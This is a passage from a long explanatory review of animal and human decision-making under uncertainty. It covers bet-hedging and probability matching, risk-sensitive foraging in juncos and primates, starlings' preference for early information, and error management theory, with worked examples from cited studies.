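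The share of seeds that germinate also varies too much from year to year to be fixed. When Clauss and Venable grew seeds from several sites under the same conditions, germination depended on the amount of water and the date, and seeds from drier places germinated under less restrictive conditions than the others. The low shares in the driest places therefore came partly from the weather there, not from seeds that were harder to germinate. *Within‐and among‐year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals* (Gremer, Kimball and Venable) distinguishes bet-hedging from predictive germination, in which seeds respond to signs that the season will be good, and notes that a plant can do both.

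Comparisons between species give broader support. The Desert Laboratory in Arizona reports from long-term records that species whose reproduction varies more from year to year germinate a smaller share of their seeds. This fits the prediction, but species differ in many other ways that could affect germination. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues say a rigorous test has to compare similar populations that face different amounts of uncertainty.

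### Random switching in bacteria and flies

Researchers can watch bacteria evolve for many generations, which is hard to do with desert plants. Leiden University's *Bacteria evolve gambling behaviour* describes an experiment that Bertus Beaumont and colleagues published in 2009. In each round, bacteria could survive only by forming colonies that looked different from the previous ones. At first they did this by mutating, and each new type replaced the old one. After eight rounds, a type appeared that randomly switched production of a jelly-like capsule on and off. It could produce different kinds of colony without further mutation, so it survived from round to round.

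The last step changed one of 6.7 million letters of DNA, although several earlier mutations had prepared the way. This is direct evidence that selection can produce random switching where none existed before. But the bacteria had to change in every round, so there were no odds for the switching rate to match, and the experiment doesn't test matching.

Flies with nearly identical genes also differ in their behaviour, and some of these differences change during a fly's life. In *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds*, Maloney, Ye and colleagues studied whether fruit flies prefer to turn left or right. Strains differed both in how much this preference varied among young flies and in how much it drifted from day to day in each fly, so selection could act on either.

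To see when drift would help, Maloney and colleagues modelled an environment that switches between two states, in which only animals with the right behaviour survive. If the environment changes with probability *q*, a lineage grows fastest when a share *q* of its members change their behaviour. The proof is the same as for the insects' eggs, with "change" and "stay" in place of "hollow" and "riverbank". In simulations of a more realistic life cycle with real environmental records, at least some drift was beneficial under 12% of the records.

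It is unknown whether the flies' drift evolved for this reason. Maloney and colleagues accept that it may be a side effect of some other trait. Preferences for light and temperature are more likely to affect survival, and Kain, Zhang and colleagues used weather data to argue that variation in them may be bet-hedging, in *Variability in thermal and phototactic preferences in Drosophila* (2015). The most demanding test would be whether the amount of variation matches what theory predicts. According to *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster*, the evidence on flies' light preferences falls well short of that standard.

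### Shared luck and separate luck

*The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) uses this theory to explain probability matching in general, in people as well as ants. The explanation doesn't require an animal to learn anything or even to have a nervous system. A follow-up, *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012), shows how much the explanation depends on which individuals share the same luck.

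Their animals nest either in a valley, where the young survive if it is sunny, or on a plateau, where they survive if it rains. The chance of sun is 75%, and an animal that chooses correctly leaves 3 offspring. If all the animals share the same weather, the numbers are the same as in the insect table, and the type that matches its choices to the odds wins. If each animal has its own weather and the population is large, then in every generation about three quarters of the animals in the valley will have sun, so no type has a disastrous year. Each type then grows by its average number of offspring, and the type that always nests in the valley wins, with an average of 2.25.

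Brennan and Lo illustrate shared luck with a simulation in which 10 animals of the matching type had 174 million descendants after 25 generations, 24 times as many as the type that chose the valley 90% of the time. This exaggerates the advantage, since the typical lead from the formula would be about tenfold. The simulated types cannot have had the same weather, because in the seventh generation the type that always chose the valley tripled while the 90% type shrank by 70%.

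A bigger difficulty is that each animal in the model makes only one choice in its life, whereas a pigeon or a person in an experiment makes hundreds, and the rewards add up instead of multiplying. Over 200 trials at 75%, maximising brings about 150 rewards and matching about 125, and no single error is a disaster. The theory therefore explains why a lineage of seeds should spread its bets, but it does not make matching the best policy in the laboratory. Explaining why animals match there requires the further assumption that they apply a rule that suited their ancestors' shared risks, even though it now earns them fewer rewards.

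### An experiment with people

Lo and colleagues tested the theory by varying what people earned for a wrong guess. They recruited 82 volunteers at MIT and analysed the results of 75. In each of 200 trials, a participant guessed which of two film stars would appear on a screen. One appeared 70% of the time, but the participants were not told this. A right guess always earned 2 points, while a wrong guess earned nothing in one condition and 1 point in the other.

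If points were offspring and everyone shared the same luck, the best strategy would be to choose the more common star 70% of the time when wrong guesses earned nothing, and every time when they earned a point. People did choose the more common star more often when wrong guesses earned a point (p = 0.022), excluding the first 50 trials, which Lo and colleagues set aside as learning. The financial incentive would suggest the opposite. Each point was worth 5 cents, so choosing the more common star 70% of the time instead of every time cost about $2.40 over the 200 trials when wrong guesses earned nothing, but only $1.20 when they earned a point.

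The result supports the theory's prediction about direction, but not about amount. Lo and colleagues acknowledge that people's behaviour did not match the model exactly. The median participant guessed right 64.5% of the time, which corresponds to choosing the more common star in roughly 86% of trials. A simpler explanation for the difference is that a wrong guess that still earns a point may feel less like a failure, so people may be less inclined to switch after it.

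It is also unclear how an inherited rule would respond to the points. A fixed tendency to spread choices would not change with the payoff, and a few cents have no obvious effect on how many offspring a person has. The effect was strong among the three quarters of participants who said they had used a strategy, and absent among the rest. This pattern fits deliberate reasoning at least as well as it fits an ancient instinct.

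### Rewards that wait

Animals may spread their choices because food in the wild often builds up while they are elsewhere. A flower refills with nectar, and insects return to a branch that a bird has cleared. In a laboratory task that copies this, a reward assigned to one side stays there until the animal collects it. The longer the animal ignores that side, the more likely it is to find a reward there.

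*Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* (Trepka, Spitmaan and colleagues, 2021) analysed 16 mice in such a task. In one version, the chance of a new reward on each trial was 40% on the better side and 10% on the worse one. If each side refills independently, a mouse that always chose the better side would get a reward in 40% of trials. After seven trials, however, the chance that a reward is waiting on the ignored side is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. A mouse that visited the worse side every seventh trial would therefore get a reward in 45% of trials overall.

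This regular schedule comes very close to the matching law, which Richard Herrnstein proposed around 1961. Under this law, an animal divides its choices among its options in the same proportions as the rewards it receives from them. The mouse on the seven-trial schedule makes 86% of its choices on the better side and gets 84% of its rewards there.

The matching law and probability matching can conflict, although Lo and colleagues treat them as the same thing. In the task with food on the left 75% of the time, an animal that matches the probabilities makes 75% of its choices on the left but gets 90% of its rewards there (0.5625 per trial, compared with 0.0625 from the right), which breaks the matching law. An animal that always goes left obeys the law, since it makes all its choices and gets all its rewards on that side.

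The mice did not follow the matching law exactly. The better side's share of their choices was smaller than its share of the rewards they received. The same was true of four monkeys in a task where rewards did not stay available until collected. When rewards do stay available, animals gain by sometimes trying the worse side, but that does not explain why they try it more often than they should.

### Competition for food

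An option can also become less attractive because too many others choose it. In a 1982 experiment, David Harper had two people throw bread to mallards on a pond at different rates, and the ducks divided themselves between the two in roughly the same proportions as the bread.

Suppose 40 ducks share 100 pieces of bread a minute, 75 at one end of the pond and 25 at the other. If all the ducks are at the richer end, each gets about 1.9 pieces, and the first duck to leave gets 25. Ducks should keep moving until there are 30 at the richer end and 10 at the poorer one, where each gets 2.5 pieces and none can gain by moving. Biologists call this an ideal free distribution. It resembles probability matching, but it describes the group and not the individual ducks. Each duck could divide its time between the ends in proportion to the bread, or 30 ducks could stay at the richer end all day and 10 at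 the poorer one.

Researchers therefore have to follow individuals. *Behavioral Lateralization and Optimal Route Choice in Flying Budgerigars* describes birds that chose between two gaps to fly through. In the model of the whole flock, the birds divided in proportion to the widths of the gaps, but individual birds favoured one gap more strongly than its width justified, and some preferred one side.

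Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja (2011), in *Collective Animal Behavior from Bayesian Estimation and Probability Matching*, assumed that individual fish match. In their model, a stickleback watches other fish to estimate the probability that each of two refuges is the better one, then chooses each refuge with that probability. The model fitted the choices of groups of two, four and eight fish with one adjustable number. But the researchers chose the matching rule partly because it needs no extra number to describe random errors, so the good fit does not rule out that fish try to pick the better refuge every time and sometimes make mistakes.

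An inherited habit of avoiding crowds might persist in a fish or a pigeon tested alone, but it can't easily explain why people spread their choices in a computer game with no competitors.

### Patterns and short memories

People often look for patterns in random sequences. In the film-star game, 44% of participants said they had found one, although there was none. Someone who thinks one star is due because the other has appeared three times will sometimes bet on the less likely outcome. Saldana and colleagues favour this explanation for people because they maximised more with three shapes than with two, and patterns are harder to look for among three. They also cite evidence that people who match more closely when there is no pattern do better when there is one.

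A simulation suggests how this could evolve. In *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012) evolved simple artificial animals to predict repeating sequences. Those with little neural capacity could not learn long sequences and came to choose the more common outcome every time. Those with more capacity learned the sequences, but when given a random one, they chose outcomes in proportion to their frequency and did worse than the simpler animals.

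Searching for patterns may nevertheless account for only a small part of the lost performance. In *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017) fitted a learning model to the choices of 84 people in a task with 70% odds. They estimated that 85% of the participants searched for patterns, but that this reduced performance by only 6%. Exploration, meaning trying the apparently worse option to learn more, reduced it by 19%, and giving too much weight to recent results reduced it by 13%.

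A short memory alone can produce exact matching. An animal that repeats a choice after a reward and switches after a failure acts as if the last result will happen again. If food is on the left 75% of the time, the animal therefore goes left 75% of the time. If it instead follows the majority of the last three results, it goes left 84% of the time, and with the last five, 90%. An animal that follows the error-correction rule with a learning rate above 0.5, and always picks the side with the higher value, also just follows the last result, so it would match the odds exactly without having learned them.

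Following recent results makes sense when the odds change often, as in the drifting climates that Lo and Zhang simulated, but it looks like a mistake in an experiment with fixed odds.

### How could researchers tell the explanations apart?

Each of these explanations can produce an overall share of choices near 75%, so that share does not distinguish between them. Their predictions differ about the order of the choices and about what should weaken matching.

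| Explanation | What the choices should depend on | What should weaken matching |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestors' shared luck | The payoff for a wrong choice, not recent results | Ancestors with separate luck |
| Rewards that wait | Time since the last visit to each side | Long experience of rewards that do not wait |
| Competition | How many others are at each option | Ancestors or a life without competitors |
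| Search for patterns | Longer runs and sequences of results | More options, or proof that the order is random |
| Short memory | The last few results | Aids to remembering earlier results |

The existing evidence counts against shared luck as the main cause of matching in the laboratory. Saldana and colleagues point out that it does not explain why young children and other primates maximise more than adult people, or why adults do so when a third option is added. In the film-star game, about half the participants made choices that depended on their own earlier ones, which would not happen if they were choosing at random with a fixed probability. A short memory and a search for patterns would both produce some dependence, though the cause could differ from person to person.

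Trying more payoffs would make the game a better test. If a wrong guess earned half a point, the shared-luck formula predicts that people should choose the more common star 83% of the time, between the 70% and 100% of the original conditions. Recording whether people switched after each wrong guess would show if the consolation payment simply made errors easier to ignore.

The most direct test would be to let populations evolve under different kinds of risk. Researchers could let fruit flies lay eggs on two foods and, in each generation, destroy each fly's eggs on one of them, with a 75% chance that the eggs on the first food survive. In some populations a single random draw would decide which food's eggs survive for all the flies, and in others each fly would get a separate draw. After enough generations, flies that share a draw should lay about 75% of their eggs on the first food, and flies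 with separate draws should lay nearly all of theirs there.

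## Why do animals sometimes take the worse gamble when they know the odds?

An animal that spreads its choices in proportion to the odds may not know which option is better. Animals can also choose badly when they seem to know the odds quite well. An observer sees only the choice, which depends on both how likely each outcome is and how much the animal gains from it.

Suppose a bird can have three seeds for certain or gamble on getting six seeds or none, with equal chances. Both options bring three seeds on average, but the gamble is riskier. Biologists use "risk" to mean variation in the reward, not danger. They call the bird risk-averse if it prefers the sure option and risk-prone if it prefers the gamble, and they call either preference risk sensitivity.

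### Gambling to survive the night

Thomas Caraco and colleagues began this line of research in 1980 with yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds. Bateson (2002), in *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences*, describes an experiment that offered juncos this choice at two temperatures. At 19°C, three seeds per trial were enough to maintain the birds' weight, and they preferred the sure option. At 1°C, three seeds were too few, and they preferred the gamble.

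Stephens explained the switch in 1981. Suppose a junco has one choice left before dark. If it needs two more seeds to survive the night, the sure option of three seeds will keep it alive, while the gamble will kill it half the time. If it needs five, three won't be enough, so the gamble is its only chance. Under the more general energy-budget rule, an animal should avoid variation in rewards if the average reward will keep it alive, and seek variation if it won't.

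The junco that needs five seeds should gamble even if the chance of getting six is only 10%. A researcher who assumed that every seed was worth the same would conclude that this bird put the chance above 50% and that the bird that needs two seeds put it below 50%, even if both birds knew it was exactly 50%. The cautious bird is not bet-hedging either, because its caution raises its own average success. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019) draw this distinction in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*.

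Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, examine the version of the rule for a whole day's foraging. If a bird's reserves at dusk are normally distributed with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and it needs reserves of *R*, then

chance of survival = 1 − Φ((*R* − *μ*)/*σ*),

where Φ is the same function as in the formulas for timing and confidence. The table assumes that the bird needs 100 units. The steady food brings the same amount every day, and the variable food has a standard deviation of 33 units.

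| Average reserves at dusk | Survival on steady food | Survival on variable food |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 6% |
| 90 | 0% | 38% |
| 110 | 100% | 62% |
| 150 | 100% | 94% |
| 230 | 100% | over 99.9% |

The choice matters most when the average is close to 100. A bird that expects 230 units loses almost nothing by gambling, so selection can hardly act on its preference. Lim and colleagues argue that an animal far from starvation can be indifferent, or even prefer the "wrong" option, without refuting the rule. They add that failures of the rule tend to come from larger species, which can survive a bad day more easily. This defence is reasonable, but it means only experiments on animals near the threshold can test the rule, and researchers seldom know exactly where the threshold is.

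### How well has the rule held?

*Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) reviewed 59 studies of 28 species. When the amount of food varied, animals were mostly risk-averse and sometimes indifferent, although in some studies their preference depended on their energy budget. When the delay before the food varied, they were always risk-prone. The energy-budget rule doesn't obviously explain why animals respond differently to variable amounts and variable delays.

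Direct tests have mostly gone against the rule. Houston and Rosenström (2023) report in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* that a later count found the predicted switch in only 10 of 35 studies. Two attempts to produce the switch in starlings by changing how much food they got failed. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, well-fed mice were indifferent to variation in sugar rewards, while hungry or thirsty mice avoided it. This is the opposite of what the rule predicts if hunger means a negative energy budget.

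The order of an animal's choices provides another test of the rule. Suppose a junco needs 11 seeds and has three choices left. Its best plan is to gamble first. If it wins six seeds, it can get the other five safely by taking three seeds twice. If it gets nothing, it has to gamble twice more and win both times. This plan gives it a 62.5% chance of surviving, compared with 50% if it gambles every time. So a bird that follows the rule may stop gambling after a win but, as Houston and Rosenström point out, never after a loss. Rats and monkeys often do the reverse, repeating a gamble after a win and abandoning it after a loss.

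The rule also assumes that food matters only for survival. In an example from the same review, surviving the night is worth 5 units of reproductive success, and having enough food to breed as well is worth another 2. A steady option that guarantees only survival is worth 5. A moderate gamble that guarantees survival and allows breeding half the time is worth 6, while a large gamble with equal chances of breeding and death is worth 3.5. Having separate food thresholds for survival and breeding could explain why rufous hummingbirds in one experiment preferred an option with intermediate variation. It also makes the theory harder to test, because researchers have to know both thresholds.

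### Risk-prone chimpanzees

Most primates that researchers have tested avoid variable rewards, but Valone notes that chimpanzees and orangutans are more often risk-prone than the others. In *Chimpanzees and Bonobos Exhibit Emotional Responses to Decision Outcomes*, chimpanzees chose the risky option 65% of the time and bonobos 39% of the time. Both species gambled less when the safe option offered more food, so they were comparing the options.

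Houston and Rosenström object that the outcomes of this gamble differed in the type of food, not the amount. The result may therefore show how much chimpanzees like the better food, not that they like variation. In *Reduced risk-seeking in chimpanzees in a zero-outcome game*, Keupp, Grueneisen and colleagues (2021) tested 23 chimpanzees with a gamble in which the bad outcome was no food. As a group, the animals ranged from indifferent to risk-averse.

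Some researchers think chimpanzees became risk-prone because their food in the wild is less predictable than that of bonobos. Others argue that Madagascar's harsh, variable environment made lemurs risk-averse. Since unpredictability has been used to explain both preferences, we can't predict which one a species will have from unpredictable food alone.

Preferences also vary within a species. Rhesus macaques often gamble in the laboratory, but they avoided variable rewards when foraging in a large enclosure. Gorillas and orangutans were indifferent to risk when a single cup might hide food, but risk-prone when the food was under one of several cups, even though the chance of finding it was the same. Among Siberian jays, breeding birds preferred the variable option, while unrelated subordinates preferred the steady one. Like an implied probability, a label such as "risk-prone" applies to an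 animal in a particular task.

### Memories that blur with size

Animals may also have risk preferences that serve no purpose. Their memories of amounts and delays are imprecise, and one influential theory assumes that the error grows in proportion to the amount or delay. The same property makes a mouse's timing less precise over longer intervals. When choosing, an animal recalls one value for each option from these imprecise memories and picks the option that seems better.

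In *Preferences for Fixed and Variable Food Sources*, Bateson and Kacelnik (1995) gave starlings a choice between five units of food and an equal chance of three or seven, always after 20 seconds. Houston and Rosenström cite an estimate that the standard deviation of a starling's memory is 40% of the true value. If that holds for each amount, and the bird picks whichever option it remembers as larger, a remembered three would exceed the remembered five 20% of the time. A remembered seven would exceed it only 72% of the time, because memories of larger rewards are vaguer. On average the bird would choose the variable option 46% of the time and the sure five 54% of the time, making it slightly risk-averse even though it knows both chances and values every unit equally.

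With delays, the same blurring favours the gamble. The starlings could also choose between a fixed wait of 20 seconds and an equal chance of 2.5 or 60.5 seconds. The 2.5-second wait is remembered precisely and seems shorter than 20 seconds about 98.5% of the time, while the 60.5-second wait is remembered so vaguely that it seems shorter about 6% of the time. The variable option therefore seems shorter in 52% of comparisons, although its average wait is 31.5 seconds. The real birds did choose it more often.

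Another possibility is that animals average the wrong quantity. Bateson suggests that they average the food per second from each visit instead of dividing total food by total time, which gives very short waits a lot of weight. A bird that did this would value an equal chance of waiting 2.5 or 60.5 seconds the same as a fixed wait of 4.8 seconds. If the preference came from memory error instead, with an error of 40% of the wait, the equivalent fixed wait would be 12.3 seconds. Researchers can test the two theories by shortening the fixed wait until the bird shows no preference, and Bateson reports that results from starlings quantitatively supported the averaging of rates.

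Proportional error cannot fully explain risk preferences. It always predicts risk aversion when a gamble's two amounts are equally likely and average the same as the sure reward. Yet Houston and Rosenström list experiments of this kind in which pigeons, rats, gorillas, orangutans, capuchins, rhesus macaques and Siberian jays were risk-prone. The theory also predicts more erratic choices than animals make. In one experiment with two variable delays, it predicts that pigeons will choose the slower option about 25% of the time, but they rarely chose it.

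Sometimes an animal avoids a gamble because it has stopped learning about it. Suppose a bird starts out expecting three seeds from both the sure option and the gamble, and it follows the error-correction rule with a learning rate of 0.5. It tries the gamble and gets nothing, so its expectation falls to 1.5. If it always picks the option with the higher expected value, it will never try the gamble again, so it can't correct its estimate. Unlike the bird with blurred memories, this bird avoids the gamble because its estimate is wrong. To prevent this, experimenters often include trials that offer only one option, so that the animal has to keep sampling both.

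### The starlings' bad bargain

In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) report the clearest case of an animal choosing badly despite good information. They adapted a pigeon experiment by Thomas Zentall and colleagues for starlings. A starling pecked one of two lit keys, then waited 10 seconds to see whether it would get two food pellets.

One key led to food on 20% of trials. As soon as the bird pecked it, the key turned one colour if food was coming and another if it was not. The other key led to food on 50% of trials. It also turned one of two colours, but food followed each colour half the time, so the bird could not tell whether food was coming until the 10 seconds were over. The bird could not use the first key's early signal to change the result or leave sooner.

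Both keys gave the same amount of food after the same wait when they gave any, so the birds should have chosen the 50% key every time. In the last three sessions, the six birds chose the informative 20% key 99.9% of the time, which lost them 60% of the food they could have had. The researchers then made the informative key give food even less often. The birds' preference did not change at 15% or 10%, though at 10% it lost them 80% of the available food. At 5% the birds varied more, but still chose the informative key about 75% of the time on average. They switched to the other key only when the informative key stopped giving food altogether.

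Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether the birds had learned what the colours meant by letting them choose directly between colours that normally appeared after a peck. The birds ranked the colours correctly. They chose the colour that guaranteed food over the two colours that signalled a 50% chance of food 89% and 83% of the time, and they chose the colour that meant no food over those two only 4% and 6% of the time. Yet they preferred the bad key to the good one more consistently than they preferred certain food to an even chance of it.

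The control does not show directly that the birds knew how often each colour appeared, but they had plenty of opportunity to learn. A full daily session included 140 trials in which only the informative key was available, and the no-food colour would have appeared in about 112 of them.

### Early bad news

Vasconcelos and colleagues think the starlings chose as if they were hunting. A predator gives up a chase once its prey is certain to escape, so learning early that it will fail saves it time. In the experiment, though, a bird that saw the no-food colour still had to wait the full 10 seconds.

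If the bird could leave as soon as it learned that no food was coming, 100 pecks at the informative key would bring 20 rewards for 200 seconds of waiting. The same number of pecks at the other key would bring 50 rewards for 1,000 seconds of waiting. The bird would therefore wait 10 seconds per reward at the informative key and 20 seconds at the other. The wait per reward would still be 10 seconds if the informative key gave food only 10% of the time, because the bird would wait only when food was coming. This fits the starlings' indifference to how rarely the key gave food.

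However, the calculation leaves out the 25 seconds between trials. With these included, a bird that was free to leave would get a reward every 135 seconds from the informative 20% key and every 70 seconds from the other. The informative key would be the better choice for such a bird only if the gap between trials were less than about 3 seconds. The explanation therefore also has to assume that the birds ignore the time between trials. Vasconcelos and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, basing it on theories of learning in which time common to all the options cancels out when an animal compares them.

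Ignoring this time makes more sense if birds usually meet prey one at a time. A bird that finds an insect must decide whether to chase it or keep searching, and the time it has already spent searching is gone either way. If it can abandon hopeless chases at once, a chase with a 20% chance of success takes only 2 seconds on average, so it may well be worth starting. In the experiment, when both keys appeared, each bird tended to choose the one it pecked faster when that key appeared alone. This suggests that the birds applied a rule for single prey to a choice between two.

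A second experiment tested whether it mattered that the news came early. For one group of six birds, the colours of the informative key appeared only after the 10-second wait. The chances of food were still 20% and 50%, but these birds almost always chose the 50% key. If starlings preferred the 20% key simply because they overestimated its chance of food, moving the news to the end should not have reversed their preference. The result shows that starlings can learn which key gives food more often.

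Pigeons value early news about delays too. In *On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards*, Macías, Machado and Vasconcelos (2024) gave seven pigeons two options that both always led to food, after an average wait of 12.5 seconds. Only one option signalled whether the wait would be short or long. The birds chose it 74% of the time when the waits were 10 and 15 seconds, and 88% of the time when they were 5 and 20. In the wild, knowing the wait in advance would help a bird more when the possible waits differ more, because it could save more time by leaving. If pigeons valued news only for its own sake, the gap between the waits should not affect how often they chose the signalled option.

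### Are the birds gambling?

Zentall's group compares the pigeons' behaviour with human gambling. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes pigeons that could choose a sure three pellets or a 20% chance of ten. A green light signalled a win and a red light a loss. The pigeons were drawn to the gamble, although it brought only two pellets on average. In *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons* (Smith, Beckmann and Zentall, 2017), pigeons chose between a large, uncertain reward and a small, certain one. As losses became more likely, they chose the large reward less often if wins had no signal, but kept choosing it if a "jackpot" signal came before each win.

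One explanation is that the signal for a win becomes rewarding in itself because food follows it, while the signal for a loss has little effect. The starlings offer some evidence against this. Vasconcelos and colleagues removed the colour that announced food for another group and kept only the one that announced none. These birds preferred the 50% key at first, but after a few sessions they chose the informative key 98% of the time. The result isn't conclusive, because the birds could have learned that an unlit key meant food, which would have made it a win signal.

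The comparison with gambling is also less general than it seemed. Macías and colleagues cite a study in which human gamblers preferred the informative option, but *Human Choice Predicted by Obtained Reinforcers, Not by Reinforcement Predictors* found that adults' choices depended more on the rewards they had received than on signals that predicted rewards. *Rats' performance in a suboptimal choice procedure implemented in a natural-foraging analogue* found that rats usually choose a 50% chance of food over a 20% chance when the wait is 10 seconds. In other versions, rats give up food to learn the outcome early, but *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* (Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues, 2022) puts the loss they accept at a minimum of 20%, compared with 80% for pigeons and starlings.

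The hunting and gambling explanations may partly describe the same thing. *Inhibition and paradoxical choice* notes that in most accounts the animal ignores the signal for no food. In the gambling explanation, people may do the same. In the hunting explanation, selection might have allowed this because a predator that leaves at once has no wasted waiting time to take into account. Neither explains why rats are so much less susceptible than starlings.

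### Bad choices and good estimates

A researcher who inferred the starlings' beliefs from their choice of key would be badly wrong. The two keys offered equal rewards after equal waits, so a bird that chose the informative key behaved as if that key rewarded it more than half the time. When the true figure was 10%, the bird would seem to have overestimated the odds at least fivefold. The colour test and the group that received late news both suggest that the error lay in the time the birds failed to count, not in their estimate of the odds.

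But these results show only that the birds ranked the odds correctly, not that they estimated each probability accurately. The choice of a junco that needs five seeds is even weaker evidence, since the bird should gamble at any chance above zero. To show that an animal has misjudged the odds, a researcher has to make sure that the animal has sampled both options, and then rule out hunger, imprecise memory and when the animal learns the outcome as reasons for its choice.

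## When does selection favour a wrong estimate?

Some psychologists and biologists have proposed that an animal can choose well because it misjudges the odds. If failing to notice a predator does far more harm than fleeing when there is none, they argue, selection may favour animals that overestimate the danger. Critics reply that unequal harms justify acting cautiously but not holding a false belief.

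### The smoke-detector principle

Manufacturers make smoke detectors very sensitive because a false alarm over burnt toast is a nuisance, while a missed fire can kill people. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies the same reasoning to panic, pain, coughing and vomiting, which do little harm when they aren't needed and protect against occasional disasters.

Suppose a needless flight does 1 unit of harm, and ignoring a predator does 100 units more harm than fleeing from it. If the chance of a predator is *p*, fleeing is better on average when 100*p* exceeds 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/101 (just under 1%). In Nesse's example, fleeing from a possible lion uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so the threshold is 1%.

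Nesse concludes that 99% of these flights will be false alarms, but that is true only of noises right at the threshold, because a louder noise is more likely to be a lion. For the mice that heard rustles in the grass, fleeing was worthwhile when the chance of a predator was above 5%. Nesse's reasoning would predict 95% false alarms, but the rate for the best mice was 70%. If the threshold fell to 1%, those mice should flee from every rustle, since a predator caused about 1.1% of even the quietest ones, and 90% of their flights would be false alarms.

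Better hearing would let the mice avoid some of these flights without taking more risks. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* models the two adaptations together. An animal's bias towards one response should depend on how the harms of the two errors compare, while its investment in telling signals apart should depend on their sum. If needless flights and missed predators both became ten times as harmful, the mice should be no more inclined to flee, but they would gain more from better hearing.

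### Error management theory

Martie Haselton and David Buss named this reasoning error management theory in 2000, when they applied it to human courtship. They argued that men overestimate women's sexual interest because missing a chance to mate reduced male ancestors' reproduction more than being rejected did. They also argued that women underestimate men's willingness to commit. Haselton and Daniel Nettle later extended the theory to many other biases, including fear of dangerous animals and the illusion of control.

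In *The evolution of error* (2013), Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues expect biases to be the norm among animals, because the two possible errors in a decision have almost never been equally harmful. One of their examples is a 1992 model by Amos Bouskila and Daniel Blumstein, in which a forager misjudges the risk of predation by a fixed percentage. Some misjudgements made almost no difference to the forager's success, and most of these were overestimates. Peter Abrams showed in 1994 that this does not hold in general. Depending on how the risks of starvation and predation trade off, an animal may do better to underestimate the risk of predation.

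McKay and Efferson (2010) distinguish biased behaviour from biased belief in *The Subtleties of Error Management*. Behaviour is biased if an animal makes one kind of mistake more often than the other, while a belief is biased if it departs systematically from what Bayes' rule would give. Mice with the best strategy flee from the wind far more often than they ignore a predator, so their behaviour is biased even if their estimates are accurate.

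If error management theory only predicts biased behaviour, it adds little to the ordinary rule of choosing the action with the best average payoff. Its new claim is that selection favours biased beliefs, and frequent false alarms are not enough to show that.

### When optimism helps and when it hurts

Nettle argued in 2004 that an animal with imperfect information does better to overestimate its chances if it would gain more from success than it would lose from failure. In *Decision-making under uncertainty* (2011), Trimmer, Houston and colleagues found that whether overestimating helps depends on how the animal forms its estimate.

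Suppose a bird gains 7 units if an attempt succeeds and loses 3 if it fails. It should try whenever the chance of success exceeds 3/(7 + 3), or 30%. In its habitat, the chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, and the bird has watched four attempts. One type of bird estimates the chance as the share of those attempts that succeeded. A Bayesian bird also uses the prior, which here means adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count.

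| Successes in four attempts | Share of successes | Bayesian estimate | Average gain from trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 17% | −1.33 |
| 1 | 25% | 33% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 75% | 67% | 3.67 |
| 4 | 100% | 83% | 5.33 |

All five rows are equally common. The first bird refuses after a single success, although trying would bring a small gain on average. Over all five rows, it gains an average of 2.20, compared with 2.27 for the Bayesian bird. If both birds add 15 percentage points to every estimate, the first bird will try after a single success, and its average will rise to 2.27, matching the Bayesian bird's original average. But the Bayesian bird will now try even after four failures, and its average will fall to 2.00.

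Optimism helps the first bird only because it makes up for the missing prior. As the bird watches more attempts, its estimate improves and the best amount of optimism shrinks towards zero. Trimmer and colleagues conclude that an animal with a sensible prior should use its Bayesian estimate without adjusting it, whatever the payoffs.

Such an estimate is right on average over all the situations the animal might meet, but it can be wrong in any one of them. With the same even prior, an animal that has seen an option produce a reward ten times out of ten should estimate its chance of reward at 11/12, or 92%, even if an experimenter has fixed it at 100%. Field and Bonsall (2018) use a similar model in *Risk evaluation and behaviour* to warn that animals may not share the experimenter's view of a test. An animal may also try something that looks unpromising to learn about it, which would look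 like optimism to anyone who considered only the first attempt.

A biased estimate can also make up for a rigid decision rule. In a hypothetical example, a mouse can flee only when it thinks a predator is more likely than not. With accurate estimates, it will flee only from the loudest rustles and leave 1.65 offspring, compared with 2.42 for mice with the best threshold. If it overestimates the odds of a predator nineteenfold, a true chance of 13% will seem like 75% and one of 4% will seem like 43%. It will then flee from exactly the right rustles and leave 2.42 offspring. A mouse that estimated the danger accurately and fled whenever it exceeded 5% would do just as well, and would not use exaggerated estimates in its other decisions.

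McKay and Efferson think the theory needs an explicit assumption that something prevented selection from producing accurate beliefs. Haselton and Nettle say it is better to expect an approaching object too early than too late. McKay and Efferson reply that it is better still to judge its arrival correctly and get ready early. Johnson and colleagues suggest several possible constraints. A biased belief might need less brain tissue, allow faster reactions, or be easier to reach by small mutations from an existing brain. These suggestions are reasonable, but each needs evidence that a flexible threshold was harder to evolve than a false belief.

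### Present costs and ancestral costs

Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) tried to separate the two explanations in an experiment with 670 people, reported in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*. Participants guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue. The state had a one-third chance of being red, and each participant received a private signal that was right 60% of the time.

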